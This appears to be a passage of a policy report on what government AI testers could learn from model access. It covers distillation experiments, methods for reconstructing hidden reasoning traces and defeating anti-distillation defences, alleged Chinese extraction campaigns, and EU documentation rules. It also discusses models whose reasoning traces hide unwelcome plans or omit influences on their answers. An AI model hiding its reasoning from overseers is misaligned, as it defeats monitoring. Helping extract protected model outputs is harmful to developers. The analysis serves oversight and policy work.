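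| Grey-box, with full token scores | The same, with less statistical noise | Exact width, and the final layer up to a transformation | Little more than black-box | Finer detection of updates | Scores that providers no longer show to customers |
| White-box | The upper limit, including after further training | All of it | Stronger tests, but no list of sources | Some clues, but no record of the method | Nearly everything in this row, unless the weights are public |

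Customers who can see the probability of each token produced already have a little grey-box access, so the 2026 attack that infers a model's width might work for them too.

The evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic have described included neither token scores nor weights, so they give foreign testers almost no advantage in learning how a model is built. A British tester could estimate a model's size or ancestry a few days before everyone else, but this head start matters little because those facts will still be useful after the model goes on sale.

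Full grey-box access would restore an easy method that providers blocked in 2024. With scores for every token, a tester could find the model's exact width using a few thousand prompts. But width is only one number, and learning it would not help a competitor improve its own model, according to Finlayson and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the final layer, because the layers beneath it are not linear. They also left open whether the attack threatens developers more than distillation already does.

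A host could keep the width secret and still give testers most of the benefit of token scores. For a multiple-choice test, testers need only the scores for the answer options. If the host returns scores for the same four options every time, the table of outputs has only four rows, so its rank can't exceed four whatever the model's width. The host would have to fix the list in advance, because a tester who could keep choosing new tokens might reconstruct the full table.

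A tester with white-box access who copied the weights would have the model itself, not just inferences about its design. Briefings may also reveal more about a developer's methods than any number of queries. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A single training technique mentioned in a meeting could therefore be worth more to a rival than knowing the model's width, depth and size.

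## Experiments on learning from a model's exposed reasoning

A rival that can't work out how a developer built a model may still be able to copy what the model does. The usual method is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Recent experiments on copying a model's reasoning mostly use mathematics problems because a computer can check the answers. Government testers care more about hacking and biological weapons, so the results may not carry over to the skills they test.

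### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Whoever does the distilling collects a set of prompts, sends them to the teacher and records what comes back. They then train the student on these pairs, adjusting its weights so that it gives a higher probability to each token the teacher wrote. If x is a prompt and the teacher's output is the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the training makes this quantity as small as possible:

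L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here p is the probability the student gives to each token, given everything before it. L is zero only if the student is certain to write the teacher's exact text. The procedure doesn't require access to the teacher's internals, so anyone with an account can try it.

The recorded output can be the answer alone, or it can include the reasoning trace. For the question 17 × 24, a student trained only on the answer sees "408" and may just memorise it. A trace might multiply 17 by 20 to get 340, multiply 17 by 4 to get 68, and add the two, which also shows the student how to work out 17 × 36.

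Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured the difference. They sent 10,000 questions on mathematics, science, programming and logic to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model whose traces anyone can read. The traces averaged about 6,100 tokens. They then trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on different parts of R1's output. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics.

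| What the student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| R1's answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 44.0 | 17.2 |
| R1's answers and a summary of each trace | 63.0 | 24.0 | 45.8 | 18.2 |
| R1's answers and full traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

Training on full traces gave higher scores than training on answers alone in every column, and answers alone made Qwen worse. Qwen barely improved on MATH500 even with full traces, apparently because its makers had already tuned it for that benchmark. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, full traces raised Qwen's score from 28.9% to 33.2% but lowered Llama's from 13.1% to 9.8%. Neither student came close to R1, which scores 91.6% on MATH500 and 87.1% on JEEBench.

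### Two influential projects from 2025

Researchers were already training small models on larger models' step-by-step explanations in 2023. Two projects from January 2025 popularized distillation from such traces, using very different amounts of data. DeepSeek had R1 write around 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them for correctness and readability, and trained open models of 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on them, according to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026). *s1* (2025) began with 59,000 examples and kept only 1,000, each pairing a question with a trace from a Google reasoning model, and the model trained on them still reasoned well.

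A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so the student probably already knew most of what it needed and learned from the traces to write out its working at length. Part of the effect may not have come from the traces. The s1 team had also shown that its model did better when made to reason for longer. They controlled the length by capping the trace or by adding the word "Wait" when the model tried to stop. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found the same pattern in models that hadn't been distilled, and attributed most or all of it to the cap.

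*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the s1 team later replaced the Google traces with traces from R1. Anyone could now distill from an open model, so a rival needed a closed model's traces only if the closed model was better. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) made distillation cheaper in *Compress-Distill*. They collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open teachers and had other models shorten them to between 9% and 21% of their original length, which cut the training text by at least 70%.

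### Why developers hide traces, and whether it works

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace, partly to stop competitors from training on the trace. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, calls distillation from reasoning traces one of the most urgent forms of the problem. It also warns that a copy may lack the original's safety measures, which *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) says often happens. Traces can also contain sensitive material such as the developer's hidden instructions, its safety policies, and users' private information.

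Summaries do prevent the simplest kind of copying. When Zhang and colleagues trained student models on the answers and summaries that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini gives customers, the Qwen student's JEEBench score fell from 28.3% to 1.6%.

To make the summaries more useful, they then trained a model to reconstruct a plausible full trace from a question, summary and answer. For training data, they took a weaker reasoning model that shows its traces and summarized those traces in the style of OpenAI's summaries. They applied the trained model to GPT-5.4 mini's outputs and trained students on the results. Collecting the 10,000 outputs cost $173. The weak model in the table is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and the strong one is R1.

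| What the student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| The weak model's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 11.3 |
| Reconstructed traces, with help from the weak model | 73.2 | 31.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 |
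| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |
| Reconstructed traces, with help from R1 | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding traces doesn't stop people from stealing a model's reasoning ability. In support of this, students trained on reconstructed traces did far better than students trained on answers and summaries. The gains over an untrained student are less impressive. When the weak model helped reconstruct the traces, Qwen gained 2 points on MATH500 and about 3 on JEEBench, while Llama gained about 6 on MATH500 and almost nothing on JEEBench. The gains were larger when R1 helped, but a rival who had R1 could have trained on R1's own traces and done about as well without paying OpenAI. Because R1 is roughly as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, the experiment can't show how much a rival would gain from a teacher well ahead of any open model.

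Raising the number of queries from 5,000 to 15,000 increased Qwen's score from 67.0% to 80.8% on MATH500 and from 38.8% to 44.5% on JEEBench. Both query counts are small by commercial standards.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger case against summaries. They point out that earlier studies measured the student straight after distillation, whereas a real company would then train it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and its correct attempts become more likely.

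Distillation can prepare a student model for reinforcement learning even when it barely improves the student's test score. If the student solves a hard problem in a fraction q of its attempts, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Suppose distillation raises q from 0.01% to 2%. The student still fails 98% of the time, so a test straight after distillation shows little progress. But the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rises from about 1% to 87%, which gives reinforcement learning correct attempts to reinforce. The traces therefore only have to be good enough for the student to succeed occasionally.

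To test this, the team summarised the traces of an open model, had a small off-the-shelf model expand the summaries into full-length traces, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the expanded traces. After distillation, this student did worse than one trained on the real traces. After reinforcement learning, the two performed essentially the same, and both beat a student that had skipped distillation.

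They repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, using the real summaries customers see. They got the hidden traces for comparison through a security flaw they had reported to the companies. Again, the expanded summaries worked about as well as the full traces. They reported all their results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic before publishing. Two UK AISI employees helped them get the computing power, so at least one foreign tester knows this weakness well.

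The experiments used only mathematics problems and student models with at most 3 billion parameters. The team left its easiest test out of the main comparison, partly because students trained on expanded summaries sometimes forgot more of that material. Javaheri and colleagues think the result would hold for larger models and for long coding tasks, but nobody has shown this yet.

Anthropic's own tests suggest the opposite for some of the skills that worry governments. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company trained models on real Claude transcripts with and without its defences. Besides summarising the trace, Anthropic now has a smaller model paraphrase the notes that Claude Fable 5 writes between steps of a long task. With the defences on, the student models improved clearly less at coding and hacking. The results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic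 calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. Javaheri and colleagues cite these tests as another example of measuring the student too early. It is unclear whether summaries protect hacking skills or only make them slower to copy, because no version of Anthropic's test includes reinforcement learning.

### Making outputs poor training material

Developers could instead leave the trace visible and alter it so that students learn badly from it. The best-known proposal is *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). Each time the teacher picks a token, the method estimates how much each option would harm a student that trained on it, and favors the harmful ones. If p is the teacher's usual probability for a token and Δ is the estimated harm, the new probability is proportional to

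p × e^(λΔ)

The developer chooses λ. When λ is zero, the teacher writes normally. Higher values make its output worse for a student to train on, but also less accurate for users.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that lowering the student's accuracy by about 40% on school-level mathematics also lowers the teacher's by 20%. Few customers would pay for a model that gets a fifth fewer answers right, and Javaheri and colleagues consider even a 10% fall too much for a company to accept.

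They also tested whether the damage lasts. They trained small student models on outputs altered at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. The altered outputs hurt the students right after distillation, but after reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings almost caught up with one trained on clean outputs. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, and it also made the teacher nearly useless.

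Newer methods rewrite the trace after the model has produced it, which avoids making the answer worse. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reports that small wording changes can interfere with distillation while keeping what a reader needs, and checks the result with human judges. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that rewriting harmed stronger student models more, presumably because they learn the corrupted patterns more thoroughly. That makes it useful as a defence against well-funded rivals. But Javaheri and colleagues expect paraphrasing to break such subtle patterns. *Hiding in Plain Sight* adds that some poisoned traces are easy to spot, so a rival could use a small model to filter them out.

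Most of these defences make models less useful to ordinary users in some way. Traces help people see how a model reached an answer and decide whether to trust it. The blogger thezvi, who supports protecting models from distillation, accepts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this leaves users with an impoverished view of what Claude is doing. Leaving steps out of the answer itself would be more effective, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a rival who wants to train on it. A narrower option is to refuse requests in a few dangerous fields, as Anthropic does with hacking requests to Fable 5. This has little effect on most customers, but it can't protect general skills such as mathematics or programming.

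### Copying a behaviour and learning the method

Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's behaviour, but the experiments give little support for the common belief that traces also reveal how the developer trained the model.

The reconstructed traces are the best evidence. In the tests by Javaheri and colleagues, a student learned as much from reasoning that a small model had largely made up as from the teacher's real reasoning. The small model knew nothing about how Anthropic or OpenAI trains models, so its traces can't have passed that knowledge on. The student benefited from having a workable path from question to answer, and many different paths would work. Zhang and colleagues found that students sometimes learned more from invented traces than from R1's real ones, probably because the real ones include dead ends.

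Later work on reconstruction openly aims to produce useful traces rather than accurate ones. *TraceForge* (2026) builds traces around answers from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol without trying to recover the hidden reasoning word for word. *RECAST* (2026) treats its reconstructions as a stand-in for the true trace. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) has a model that already knows the answer write its reasoning as if seeing the question for the first time.

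The student also isn't trained the same way as the teacher. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes models that learn to reason by imitating someone else's traces from models that learn through reinforcement learning, producing their own traces. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on R1 but trained the small R1 models by imitation alone. A company that knew only how to imitate could repeat the imitation step but not the reinforcement learning, and would need a new teacher each time it wanted a better model.

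Full traces could still tell a rival some things about the teacher:

| What a rival might want to know | What full traces could show |
|---|---|
| How much the model reasons before answering | The exact amount, although some providers already disclose it by billing customers for reasoning tokens |
| Whether it checks its work, backtracks or tries several approaches | Yes, and the rival can imitate the habit |
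| What instructions and safety policies the developer gives it | Sometimes, if the model repeats them while reasoning |
| Whether the developer trained it on another company's outputs | Perhaps, since families of models have recognisable reasoning styles |
| What the developer rewarded during training | Hints at most, such as a habit that appears in every trace |
| Which data the developer used, in what order, and with how much computing power | Almost nothing |

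For the last two rows, a rival would do better to read what the developer has published or talk to its staff. According to Javaheri and colleagues, DeepSeek alternated distillation and reinforcement learning three times when it built R1. That detail is valuable to a competitor, and it comes from DeepSeek's own paper. A competitor would struggle to guess it from any number of R1's traces, even though they are public.

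Traces are also an unreliable guide to a model's actual reasoning. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) cites evidence that leading models often fail to mention hints that influenced their answers. A tester who reads a model's stated reason for choosing a method can't be sure it is the real one, and has even less basis for inferring what happened in training months earlier.

A few cases fall in between. If traces showed a technique that rivals hadn't thought of, such as an unusual way of checking an answer, the rivals could adopt the idea and find their own way to train for it. That would have been very useful in 2024, when long reasoning was new. Several open models now reason at length in full view, so a closed model's traces probably reveal fewer new techniques, although a model far ahead of the open ones might still have some.

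### How many outputs a rival needs

Experiments have used from 1,000 to more than a million examples, depending on what the student model can already do and how broad a skill it has to learn.

| Example | Number of outputs |
|---|---|
| *s1* | 1,000, chosen from 59,000 |
| Students in Zhang and colleagues' query test | 5,000 to 15,000 |
| Anthropic's rough minimum for a distillation attack | 10,000 |
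| OpenThoughts, a public set of reasoning examples | 114,000 |
| *Compress-Distill*, for each teacher | 283,000 |
| DeepSeek's small R1 models | 800,000 |
| OpenThoughts3, its successor | 1.2 million |

Anthropic also counts an attack as successful only if the outputs noticeably improve the student model at coding, hacking or biology. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports the largest figure, Anthropic's claim that the alleged campaigns involved more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes 150,000 examples as "only scratching the surface" when training a language model.

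An evaluation usually produces fewer examples. UK AISI's comparison of open and closed models on hacking gave each Chinese model 350 attempts at narrow tasks and ten runs on the range "The Last Ones", or 360 examples if each attempt or run counts as one. Tests on other ranges would add a few dozen. According to rud.is, the institute ran a single challenge 122 times across several models over four days in July 2026.

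Question sets could push the total much higher. If the tester also asks 2,000 biology questions ten times each to reduce statistical noise, that adds 20,000 short outputs, more than Anthropic's minimum, but only 2,000 different questions. The 10,000 questions in Zhang and colleagues' experiments were all different, and new questions probably teach a student model more than extra answers to the same ones. The 360 long hacking runs could count for more than their number suggests, because each contains many replies. At 100 replies per run, they would yield 36,000 pieces of reasoning, though all about the same few dozen problems.

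These figures are for a tester that keeps every trace and runs only the tests it needs. A tester that wanted to distill the model could send more questions. Ten thousand of them cost Zhang and colleagues $173, so neither money nor a short testing period would prevent this. The host would have to notice that a supposed test of biological knowledge included thousands of ordinary programming problems, which shouldn't be hard if it keeps a query log and checks it.

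Once a model is on sale, its customers can do all of this too, and Javaheri and colleagues' results suggest that the summaries customers see are nearly as useful as full traces, at least for mathematics. So a dishonest tester would gain little from the evaluation. The risk is much greater with a model that the developer offers only to invited organisations, such as Claude Mythos Preview, or with a helpful-only version that writes out whole cyberattacks. Most companies and governments have no legitimate way to obtain those outputs, so training a student model on them could give it abilities that its maker could not easily get elsewhere.

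A rival would also need computing power to use the outputs it collected. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the student model's final ability depends on training compute as well as the number of outputs. This constrains a small institute much more than a government that can give the transcripts to a national AI company.

### Why testers ask for full traces anyway

A reasoning summary written to be useless to anyone trying to copy the model may also leave out what a safety tester needs. The tester wants to know whether the model failed a task or refused it, whether it noticed that it was being tested, and whether it considered deceiving anyone. If another model writes the summary, it could drop the one sentence that shows this. According to thezvi, Anthropic's argument that its models lack strong hidden abilities depends heavily on their reasoning traces, so an outside tester who can't see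 the traces can't check much of that argument.

Full traces are useful only if the developer hasn't trained the model to write reassuring ones. A model rewarded partly for how its reasoning looks may learn to keep unwelcome plans out of the trace without giving them up. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that accidentally training models this way makes their traces much weaker evidence of whether they mean to misbehave. Anthropic's August 2026 report estimates that this mistake affected 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had more than once believed it had fixed almost all such errors, and then found more.

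A tester could not have found this even by reading every trace. Anthropic found it by examining its own training process. A tester who wants to rely on traces therefore has to ask how the developer trained the model, and the answer is much closer to the secrets rivals would pay for than the traces are. The developer can disclose only how often its training graded the reasoning and keep the rest of its method private.

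Sharing full traces may be easier than the developers' caution suggests. A few hundred from agreed tests would let the tester check most of what it wants to know about a model's intentions, and that is far fewer than most distillation experiments have used. Even a few hundred may not be perfectly safe, because the s1 result shows that a strong student model can learn from very little. Hacking traces need more care whatever their number, because one record of a successful attack can teach a human reader a technique that works on real systems.

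## Reports of large-scale distillation by foreign companies

American AI companies and the US government accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models with far more data than the published experiments used. Most of the evidence comes from the accusers, who hold the account records and have published little of them. The alleged campaigns ran through customer accounts and resellers, so they give some idea of what a foreign state could get from a model without being invited to test it.

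### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic published the first detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, on 23 February 2026. The company counted more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax, for a total of over 16 million. These came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy customer.

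Anthropic says the campaigns stood out because many accounts sent variations of the same narrow prompts. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade answers against a rubric to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. It also had Claude suggest politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. MiniMax targeted coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

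Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases on what other companies had seen. It traced the metadata to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That would be strong evidence if outsiders could see it, but Anthropic published no logs, and its one sample prompt is an approximation.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives larger numbers than earlier reports. It accuses seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below assume that each campaign ran for the whole period.

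| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu AI | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million, more than ten times the February figure. The other two companies are MiniMax, which allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company, and SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

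Many of these exchanges were not straightforward training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the answers for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. The total is therefore a better measure of how heavily these companies used Claude than of how much they learned from it.

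The Alibaba figure is much higher than the one Anthropic gave US lawmakers in June. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told them that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Both counts can be right only if the operators generated another 122 million or so in the following eight weeks, about 2.2 million a day, or if Anthropic later found earlier traffic that it had missed. The first is possible, since Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day.

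Moonshot and DeepSeek also exposed Chinese and Russian government business to an American company by passing customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic describes a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who thought he was using Moonshot's Kimi and uploaded surveillance records of one person from cameras across Chengdu. DeepSeek relayed requests that contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic could read all of this because it kept and examined the traffic.

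### OpenAI and Google

In a 12 February memo to the House select committee on China, OpenAI wrote that it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways round its access restrictions, according to Just Security and a Reuters story in The News International. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work. OpenAI had been raising the issue privately since shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to the Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026).

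OpenAI gave more detail on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. Starting in early July, it had seen attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. They peaked on 24 and 25 July with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI linked a core group of the users to people associated with Moonshot, but wasn't sure that everyone involved belonged to one operation. It gave no success rate, but if two-thirds of the requests had worked, they would have produced more than the 10,000 examples that Anthropic treats as a rough minimum for a distillation attack.

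Moonshot had denied in July that it made Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

The closest thing to an independent check is an August paper in which eight researchers from seven institutions showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from leading American models. According to The Stack, they suggested that Moonshot may have found a way to do this, and they also implicated Zhipu's GLM-5.2. OpenAI has confirmed that outside researchers had reported real weaknesses, and Tom's Hardware reports that those researchers' attacks no longer worked after the companies responded. This is good evidence that extraction was possible in July, but it is weaker evidence about who did it, and it doesn't test Anthropic's figures.

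Google's claims are narrower. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to copy its abilities in languages other than English. Google says it detected the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning. It blames companies and researchers around the world for such attempts but names none of them. It also reports no direct attacks on its models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. In April Mahmood told the House select committee that all the major American AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese companies of distillation, and cited this report. However, the report's account of the extraction attempts doesn't mention China.

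In the newest allegation, The Information reported in October, citing people with direct knowledge, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. OpenAI and the two Chinese companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published logs or training data to support the report. If the report is true, DeepSeek used Astra's outputs in a model that it launched 44 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra.

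### The US government's response

In a memo to government departments on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. The government promised to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate their defences, according to PC Gamer. Kratsios argued that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. The State Department then sent its diplomats a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and told them to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander".

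Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would worry Chinese developers. Anthropic's dates support his view, since the company reported that Alibaba's campaign began the day before the memo and grew over the summer.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu to the list. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. They also rejected DeepSeek's claim to have trained R1 with very little computing power, Caixin Global (2026) reported.

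The agencies said that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic has published. Because of the export directive, Fable had been on sale for only about a month when Moonshot was due to release K3's weights, which left little time to collect the data and train on it. Anthropic says that Moonshot's traffic went mostly to Opus models, and it mentions Fable as a target only in Zhipu's case. The agencies may have information that Anthropic left out. But Caixin Global says that OpenAI and Anthropic championed the investigation, so the advisory may not be an independent check on the two companies' claims.

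### How much distillation explains

Developers, including the accusers, routinely distill their own models into smaller versions, which Anthropic calls a legitimate practice. The dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, discussed Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's own $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright case. IBTimes UK notes that most of the allegations concern breaches of service agreements and that no court has ruled on them. Anthropic's September report also alleges that stolen credit cards and access keys were involved, which would be criminal regardless of one's view of distillation.

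The accusers also have something to gain. Anthropic supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, and argued in February that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as proof that the limits don't work, when much of it comes from American models. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a Chinese state media article, quotes an expert, Tian Feng, who sees the charges as an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind the American companies. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

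These interests are a reason to want the logs published, but not to dismiss the charges. Some distillation almost certainly happened. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with each other, separately linked activity on their own systems to Moonshot staff or associates. An outside paper also points to Moonshot.

It is much less clear how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify this. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February could not explain much of a leading model's ability, but the totals from the summer are too large to dismiss in the same way. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, though an outside group would have to repeat that work to confirm it. Zhipu,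 Alibaba and the others would also hardly have kept replacing banned accounts for months if the outputs were useless to them, although some of them also wanted Claude's help with ordinary engineering.

The next year may better show how important distillation has been. Anthropic said in October that its new defences had cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, according to The Indian Express. IBTimes UK reports claims that the Chinese companies then turned to OpenAI because its defences were looser. If OpenAI's defences also improve, and open-weight models fall further behind than the 4 to 7 months that UK AISI measured in July, distillation was probably important. If the lag stays the same, either the American companies have overstated distillation's importance or the Chinese companies have found a way around the defences.

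### What a tester's account would add

A state can collect outputs from a model that is on sale without joining an evaluation. Alibaba's alleged traffic on its peak day was about 80 times the 36,000 replies that a British-style hacking evaluation might produce. A state could also get saved conversations without sending any queries itself. SenseTime's alleged purchases suggest that anyone can buy them, and a government could ask its own companies for theirs.

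Official testers can access models that these channels apparently have not reached. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the public. However, US officials reportedly feared in June that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

Safeguards would also make a difference. Zhipu's researchers tried to copy Fable 5's hacking skills but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They switched to Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, and to another American company's model, explicitly because they judged the safeguards weaker. A helpful-only version of Fable 5 would have given them the results they wanted. The difference between the helpful-only and safeguarded versions may be smaller than this suggests, because Anthropic also finds that copying a model's general reasoning helps with hacking and biology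 even when the copied exchanges contain little about either.

Fuller reasoning traces from testing offered distillers little extra in July, when Chinese companies could allegedly recover hidden reasoning through ordinary accounts. They are probably more valuable now. As developers close these routes, testers may legitimately receive full traces that customers can no longer get, which makes evaluation access more attractive to a distiller.

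There doesn't seem to be a public case of anyone distilling a model through an official evaluator. The closest thing to one is Anthropic's remark in February that security research programmes were among the routes people most often abused to open fraudulent accounts. Those programmes give outside researchers accounts on commercial models, so the remark is much less relevant to a government institute that the company knows by name.

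The lack of known cases is not very reassuring, since so few institutes have had this kind of access and nearly all of them belong to American allies. Developers also have to be able to notice a case for it to become known. Anthropic found the Chinese campaigns by studying stored traffic, but UK AISI wants hosts not to log its tests at all. Anthropic says researchers linked to hostile states have already abused no-retention terms, among other methods, to hide their work with Claude. A host that agrees not to keep a tester's prompts could still count them and cap the number at what the agreed tests need.

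## Documents that regulators demand from foreign developers

Regulators can demand documents from a developer, while voluntary testers see only what the developer chooses to share. The EU makes the most detailed demands. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, so American and Chinese developers must provide the same documents as European ones. China and South Korea have their own rules.

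### The EU's documentation duties

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act, as amended up to July 2026, sets the main duties for developers of general-purpose models. A developer must keep technical documentation on each model, including how the developer trained and tested it, and give this to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The developer must also give information about the model to companies that want to build it into their own products (downstream companies) and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training used more than 10²³ computing operations.

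Prighter's *Annex XI*, a copy of the list in the law, sets out the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Developers must describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods, and main design choices, with the reasons for those choices. They must also describe the type and origin of the data, how they filtered it, and the computing power, time and energy used in training. These requirements apply "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so the leading developers can expect to provide the most documentation.

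The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the Commission is reviewing. Under *Article 55*, developers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure. Their documentation must also describe their evaluation methods and results. Where applicable, it must cover their attempts to attack their own models, their fine-tuning, and how the system's software components fit together.

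Developers that release a model openly, including its weights, don't have to provide the technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The systemic-risk exception matters most for Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, because anyone can download their models' weights but only the companies have the training records.

Most of these documents describe models already on sale, so they give the regulator little advance notice. An exception is the notification required by Article 52, which a developer must send to the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the systemic-risk threshold. If the developer sends it before or during training, the Commission could learn about a large new model months before its launch.

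### Who sees what on the Model Documentation Form

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, turns Annex XI into a questionnaire called the *Model Documentation Form*. The Form marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. Downstream companies receive their items without asking. The AI Office must request its items, and national authorities must request theirs through the AI Office. Each request must state a legal basis and a purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. A developer could therefore complete the Form without ever sending most of it to anyone.

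The table lists the items roughly by their value to a rival developer. The word counts are the lengths the Form recommends.

| Item | AI Office, on request | National authorities, on request | Downstream companies, automatically | Value to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods, and reasons for the main choices | About 600 words | The same | Nothing | High if the answer is specific |
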